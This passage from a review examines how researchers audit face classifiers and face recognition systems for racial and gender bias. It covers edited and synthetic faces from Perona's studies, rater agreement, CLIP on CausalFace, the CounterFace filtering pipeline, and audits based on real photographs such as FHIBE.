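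This objection is stronger against studies of prosecutors than against studies of face classifiers, because a classifier receives only pixels, and the investigator can change those and see what happens. But it still limits how investigators should describe their results. Edited faces can support the causal claim that darkening the skin in these pictures didn't raise the error rate. The 2020 paper's evidence about skin colour doesn't establish the much broader claim that race doesn't affect the error rate. The 2023 finding that race affects accuracy likewise concerns a particular set of changes to the image, which a classifier's labels helped to define.

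Relying on perception also means that the method can't detect mistakes that people share with the classifier. If raters and a classifier both mistake a short-haired woman for a man, the method counts the classifier's answer as correct. With a photograph of a real woman, an investigator could check the label by asking her.

### How far do raters agree?

In the 2020 study, the typical standard deviation among the five people who rated an image was about 0.1 for most attributes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring answers on the six-point skin colour scale were 0.2 apart, so most raters chose the same answer or the next one. In the 2023 study, the typical standard deviation for judgments of identity was about 0.3. Liang and colleagues call this good consistency, which is generous given that answers spread evenly over all five options would have a standard deviation of about 0.35.

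Newer studies suggest that people agree on roughly how dark someone's skin is, but not on the exact tone. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had annotators label photographs of 1,000 people on the ten-tone Monk scale. The annotators chose the same tone only 38.8 per cent of the time, but were within one tone 88 per cent of the time. This disagreement matters less for the 2020 study, which only had to separate light skin from dark and discarded the faces in between.

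The choice of scale is a bigger weakness. The 2020 raters used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), it represents darker skin tones poorly. The 2020 labels may therefore be good enough to identify dark-skinned faces but too coarse to show whether errors rise among the darkest.

Race is harder to label than skin tone because there is no agreed list of categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a huge collection of web images, describes an objectively valid list as impossible. The audit's labelled examples include only pictures for which three AI models all assigned the race that the caption suggested. A rule like this makes labels more consistent by favouring people who look typical of a category.

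Synthetic faces may be easy to label for the same reason. Two people labeled every image in *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of synthetic faces with and without expressions of pain. They agreed completely on gender and age and almost completely on race, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). High agreement on generated faces could mean that the raters are reliable, or that the generator produces stereotypical faces.

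Labels also depend on who provides them. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label the skin tones of 19 people, each shown in both good and difficult lighting. The two groups differed significantly on three images. In the examples the paper examines closely, the Indian photographers chose lighter tones than the Americans. With that many images, one or two differences could easily arise by chance, but a larger study of crowd workers in five regions also found systematic differences. Schumann and colleagues recommend using raters from varied backgrounds and more raters per image.

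### Who decides that two faces match?

Identity is the hardest label to justify, because a synthetic face has no real identity to check against. Suppose the nine raters scored a pair 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0 means "likely same" and 1 means "likely different". Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores leaves an average of 0.25. The pair would count as the same person at the main analysis's threshold of 0.3, but as two different people at a threshold of 0.2. Liang and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 and found the same overall trends.

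It is odd, though, to treat the majority view of crowd workers as the truth in a test of face recognition. Liang and colleagues themselves write that the best systems outperform expert face analysts, yet their method counts any disagreement between such a system and the crowd as the system's error.

The disagreements could also be more common for some races than others. People are better at telling apart faces of their own race, a tendency known as own-race bias. If most of the raters were White, their judgments of Black and East Asian faces would be less reliable. A model that was equally accurate for every group would then appear to make more errors on those faces, which is the pattern the 2023 study reported.

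Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't ensure that their raters came from different regions of the world. Studies that use photographs can have the same problem. One person living in Europe labelled all the photographs for *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), and the paper warns that this may have led to more mistakes on Asian faces. But that team could check doubtful labels against the identities of real people, and estimated that more than 98 per cent were correct.

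Liang and colleagues report that the raters' scores had similar distributions for every demographic group. This makes a large own-race bias unlikely, but a small one could still matter. Each group has about 6,000 pairs that were meant to show different people, so a false match rate of 1 per cent is about 60 pairs. If raters mistook 60 of a group's 2,000 same-person pairs for different people, and the model accepted all 60 as matches, its measured false match rate for that group would roughly double. A comparison of distributions could easily miss those 60 pairs because they are only 3 per cent of the group's same-person pairs.

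## How have later researchers reused and tested the method?

The raters' judgements still matter because other researchers have reused the images from the 2023 study. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, including Perona, named the dataset CausalFace and used 18,000 of its images to study CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with text.

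### CLIP and the faces of Black women

CLIP converts pictures and phrases into vectors. The better a phrase fits a picture, the higher the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hausladen and colleagues took adjectives from two psychological theories of how people judge each other, and scored each face for each adjective by

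cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The subtraction is necessary because the neutral phrase itself fitted some groups better than others. It fitted Asian women best and Black men worst.

The scores cover eight dimensions, including warmth and competence. Frowning Black women had the lowest scores of the six groups on seven of the eight. Black women's scores rose most steeply with a smile on several dimensions, and those with the broadest smiles had the highest competence scores of any group.

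The team measured how much the scores changed between pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. This supports Perona's case against observational tests, because the usual photograph collections don't record expression, so expression can act as a hidden confounder.

Switching to a different starting face of the same race and gender changed the scores the most. The shared starting faces in CausalFace help prevent this variation from creating false differences between groups, but 100 faces is a small sample to generalise from.

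Hausladen and colleagues also tested whether CLIP treats CausalFace like real photographs. They compared it with two labelled photograph collections, FairFace and UTKFace, on six measures and concluded that the three datasets were similar. For example, CLIP matched 51 per cent of the White faces in CausalFace more closely to "a photo of a person" than to "a photo of a white person", compared with 54 per cent in FairFace and 33 per cent in UTKFace. The exception they note is that, when CLIP ranked images by how well they matched a phrase, White faces took only about half of their fair share of the top 1,000 places in CausalFace but roughly their fair share in the photographs.

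The two photograph collections also differ from each other, so "similar" is a loose standard. Agreement on averages also doesn't show that a particular pattern is real. In CausalFace, the competence scores of Black women fall steeply with age, but neither photograph collection clearly shows the age trends that set Black women apart. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled pose, lighting and expression hide these trends in the photographs. They may be right, but a flaw in how the generator ages Black women's faces would produce the same disagreement, and the six measures don't show which explanation is correct.

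The images also differ slightly in brightness. Men and women differ by at most about 4 per cent. Asian faces have the lightest backgrounds and White faces the darkest. The team corrected a similar link between brightness and smiling, but left the differences between groups for future research. These differences are much smaller than the deliberate lighting changes, so they probably can't explain the extreme scores for Black women, though nobody has tested this.

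The paper overstates one earlier result. It says the 2020 study found the commercial classifiers' errors on darker-skinned women to be "better explained by bias in the test sets", but that study didn't test any commercial classifiers.

### CounterFace's stricter filter

Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed outside criticism in *COUNTERFACE*, which addresses both of Perona's datasets by name. They object that the datasets cover few attributes (six in the 2020 transects and four in CausalFace) because paying people to check images is expensive. They also object that the checks covered only the attributes under study, so other features could change unnoticed, as the earrings did in 2020.

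Their own dataset, CounterFace, consists of pairs of images, one with an attribute and one without it. Each pair has to meet three requirements:

- Validity: the edit leaves no unnatural flaws and the person stays the same.
- Correctness: the intended attribute really has changed.
- Specificity: no other attribute on the list has changed, apart from closely related ones.

For example, if the software adds a beard to a man and also darkens his skin, the pair can meet the first two requirements but fails the third.

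The team began with 150 celebrity names for each of eight groups (East Asian, Indian, Black and White men and women). A diffusion model generated several faces from each name, a technique Rosenberg and colleagues had used to get more varied people. Two editing programs, one based on diffusion and one on a GAN, then added or removed each of 20 attributes, which gave 144,000 candidate pairs. The team filtered these with two sets of models. One set checked for visual flaws, and the other, made up of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini, answered questions about which attributes were present. Filtering continued for each combination of attribute and group until 75 pairs had been accepted or no candidates remained, which left 11,821 pairs in total.

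Of the 26,733 pairs that met the first two requirements, only those 11,821 also met the third. More than half of the otherwise successful edits had changed something else on the list, at least according to the models that checked them. Perona's teams used different editing methods, so the figure doesn't apply to their images, but it shows how common the problem can be even with newer tools.

Ramesh and colleagues tested six face recognition systems, including Amazon's Rekognition and the open-source AdaFace. They set each system's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, then measured how often it failed to match a face with its edited version. When they repeated the test without the third requirement, this false non-match rate rose for most combinations. The increase was small for hairstyles and large for facial hair and for items that cover the face. A test that doesn't account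 for unintended changes can therefore make a system look much worse than it is.

The table shows some of the false non-match rates with all three requirements in force, rounded to whole percentages.

| Group | Rekognition, thick beard | AdaFace, thick beard | Rekognition, sunglasses | AdaFace, sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian men | 24 | 32 | 24 | 39 |
| East Asian women | 56 | 54 | 29 | 48 |
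| Indian men | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Indian women | 19 | 17 | 3 | 16 |
| Black men | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Black women | 28 | 28 | 4 | 15 |
| White men | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| White women | 40 | 39 | 3 | 21 |

With 75 pairs, each pair accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but many of the differences here are large. All six systems had unusual trouble with bearded East Asian men. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that such men are rare in the systems' training data. Another possible explanation is that the editing software changes East Asian faces more than other faces when it adds a beard.

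Rekognition made no errors on changes of skin tone, and the other systems made relatively few. This doesn't confirm the 2020 result, because CounterFace tests whether a system still recognises someone whose skin tone has changed, while the 2020 study tested whether classifiers make more errors on people with dark skin.

CounterFace also contains only same-person pairs, so it can't be used to measure how false match rates differ between groups. The team set the thresholds using random pairs of different people, not matched by race or gender. If a system scores all Black men's faces as similar, it will rarely reject a true match between two pictures of the same Black man, and the low rates of missed matches for Black men in the table will look like good performance. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting both kinds of error for every group.

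### How reliable is the filter?

CounterFace replaces most of the human judges with models, whose own biases may affect the test. To check the filter, Ramesh and colleagues had about three people judge each of 1,583 pairs. They report that up to 84 per cent of the accepted pairs met the requirements, but this includes every pair on which at least one respondent agreed with the filter. By majority vote, the figure falls to 63 per cent. The lower figure is fairer, although some disagreement is inevitable with attributes such as "heavy makeup".

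Respondents were more confident about identity, and in 95 per cent of the pairs a majority judged that both images showed the same person. In the other 5 per cent, a system that rejects the match may be right, but the test counts it as wrong.

The evidence for the individual checkers is thin. For most attributes, the team chose the best model for each group using only ten faces, five with the attribute and five without. The skin-tone checker compared two faces and had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On East Asian women it was right 7 times out of 15 (46.7 per cent). Ramesh and colleagues advise caution about the skin-tone results for that group. The problem could also affect that group's other results, because the filter is supposed to reject any edit that accidentally changes skin tone. This is unlikely to matter much for Rekognition, since skin-tone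 changes didn't cause it any errors.

The checkers are models from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better, and the pipeline is designed to let researchers swap them in. It is also cheap, because the model fees were only about $650, compared with the roughly $6,000 that the 2020 team spent on annotations. The $650 excludes payments to the people who answered the four surveys.

CounterFace can't easily confirm or refute the 2023 results. Smiling is the only attribute it shares with CausalFace, and the results for smiling disagree. Ramesh and colleagues ran one of the six systems, ArcFace, on both datasets. On CausalFace it failed to match 50 per cent of the pairs in which a Black woman's smile changed, the worst result for any group, but on CounterFace its error rate for Black women was much lower than for other groups. The two datasets differ in their faces, edits and checks, and the public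 version of CausalFace doesn't record whether an edit to one attribute changed the others. The threshold may also have been wrong for CausalFace, because Ramesh and colleagues set it with their own synthetic faces. ArcFace failed on up to 95 per cent of the CausalFace pairs in which the head turned, which suggests that the threshold was too strict for those images.

The 2020 transects are even harder to re-examine. Ramesh and colleagues could find no public copy of them.

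### Other audits with edited people

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, don't refer to Perona's work, but they share the general concern that fully synthetic images may inherit the generator's biases. They instead edited only the faces in 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. Using a Google image editor, they made ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman of each of five races with the same clothes, pose and background. The race and gender came out as intended in 97.9 per cent of the 480 images.

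The team then tested five models that accept both pictures and text. When the models had to choose which of two versions of a photograph showed the higher earner, they favoured men and often ranked Black women last. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group nearly every time in 79 per cent of the 45 possible pairings of the ten groups.

Chen and colleagues also compared their images with VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs with varied clothing and backgrounds. They measured how far Gemini's salary guesses for each group differed from its guesses overall. For Black people the measure was 19.4 on the ordinary photographs and 3.9 on the edited ones, and it fell for every other group too. For guesses about education, however, it rose for several groups. Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona had found that matching widened the gap between men and women, so confounders can evidently exaggerate a bias or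 hide one. The comparison with VisBias isn't controlled, because the two datasets show different people. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about causes than Perona's teams, and describe their results as disparities under one editing procedure, not as a strict causal breakdown.

*Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests five programs for detecting computer-generated faces, using pairs of faces that differ in one attribute. Several attributes affected the accuracy of particular detectors, even after a statistical correction for 250 comparisons. The detectors had largely unrelated biases on the same images, which the paper takes as evidence that the biases came from the detectors and not from the image generators.

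This reasoning also applies to Perona's method. If flaws in the images cause errors, different systems should tend to make errors on the same faces. By that test, CounterFace's images of bearded East Asian men are suspect, because all six systems did poorly on them. The test isn't conclusive, though, since systems with similar training data can also share a real bias.

In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and Das Gupta (2025) generated 10,000 faces, balanced across five groups, to study bias in face recognition. They attribute 42 per cent of what they call residual bias to lighting, and report a correlation of about 0.85 between results on synthetic faces and photographs. Hausladen and colleagues also found lighting to be important in their work with CLIP.

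### Tests with real photographs

Perona has also continued to work with photographs. With three colleagues at Caltech he wrote *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, which describes a way to test commercial services without labelling any faces by hand. The team wanted test data that outsiders could inspect, unlike the secret photographs that the American government uses. They chose recently published pictures to reduce the chance that the companies had trained on them. They agree that confounders are a concern in tests that use photographs, and write that for now researchers need both observational and experimental tests.

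The test begins with a web search for each name on a list. Many of the faces it finds belong to someone else, so the test has to filter them out. For every pair of faces found under a name, each service scores how likely they are to show the same person. Suppose a search returns ten faces, seven of the right person and three of different strangers. If the scores are perfect, the matrix of scores has a seven-by-seven block of ones, ones on the rest of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 7, the size of the block, and the corresponding eigenvector is non-zero only for the seven faces that belong together. The test then accepts faces by a majority vote of the services.

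The team tried this on 80 celebrities and 2,755 Olympic athletes, using five cloud services. The automatic labels agreed with hand labels for about 99.5 per cent of the celebrity faces and 97.8 per cent of the athletes' faces. The hand labelling, which the team did only to check the method, took 200 hours.

Rekognition and Verigram, two of the more accurate services, made markedly more errors on Asian women than on other celebrities. The pattern differed for the athletes, so the team thinks it prudent to assume that much of the apparent bias comes from the test photographs. But CounterFace also found that Rekognition did worst on East Asian women for most attributes. The two tests use different images and measure errors differently, so their agreement is better evidence of a real weakness in Rekognition than either result alone.

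The services choose the labels, so if most of them confuse the same two people, the labels will contain the same mistake. The test also drops names for which it can't find one clear group of faces, which makes the services look slightly better than they are. It is unsuitable for difficult cases such as masks or identical twins.

Sony AI took a slower approach with a dataset called FHIBE. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone pictured gave consent and can withdraw it, and the median payment was twelve times the applicable minimum wage. About 45 per cent of the images come from Africa, which is underrepresented in most photograph collections.

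The people in FHIBE reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns. Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes and harm people when the guess is wrong. This general objection to labeling photographs applies only partly to Perona's method. Because his faces are synthetic, a wrong label can't harm the person pictured, but the labels can still reinforce stereotypes about what a group looks like. Self-reports can also reveal mistakes that human raters and software both make.

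Tests with FHIBE have already revealed some new problems, including worse performance on older people. It remains an observational dataset, though its detailed labels for features such as hairstyle and lighting let researchers adjust for many confounders. Small groups are a bigger difficulty, because sorting the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 combinations, half of which have nine images or fewer.
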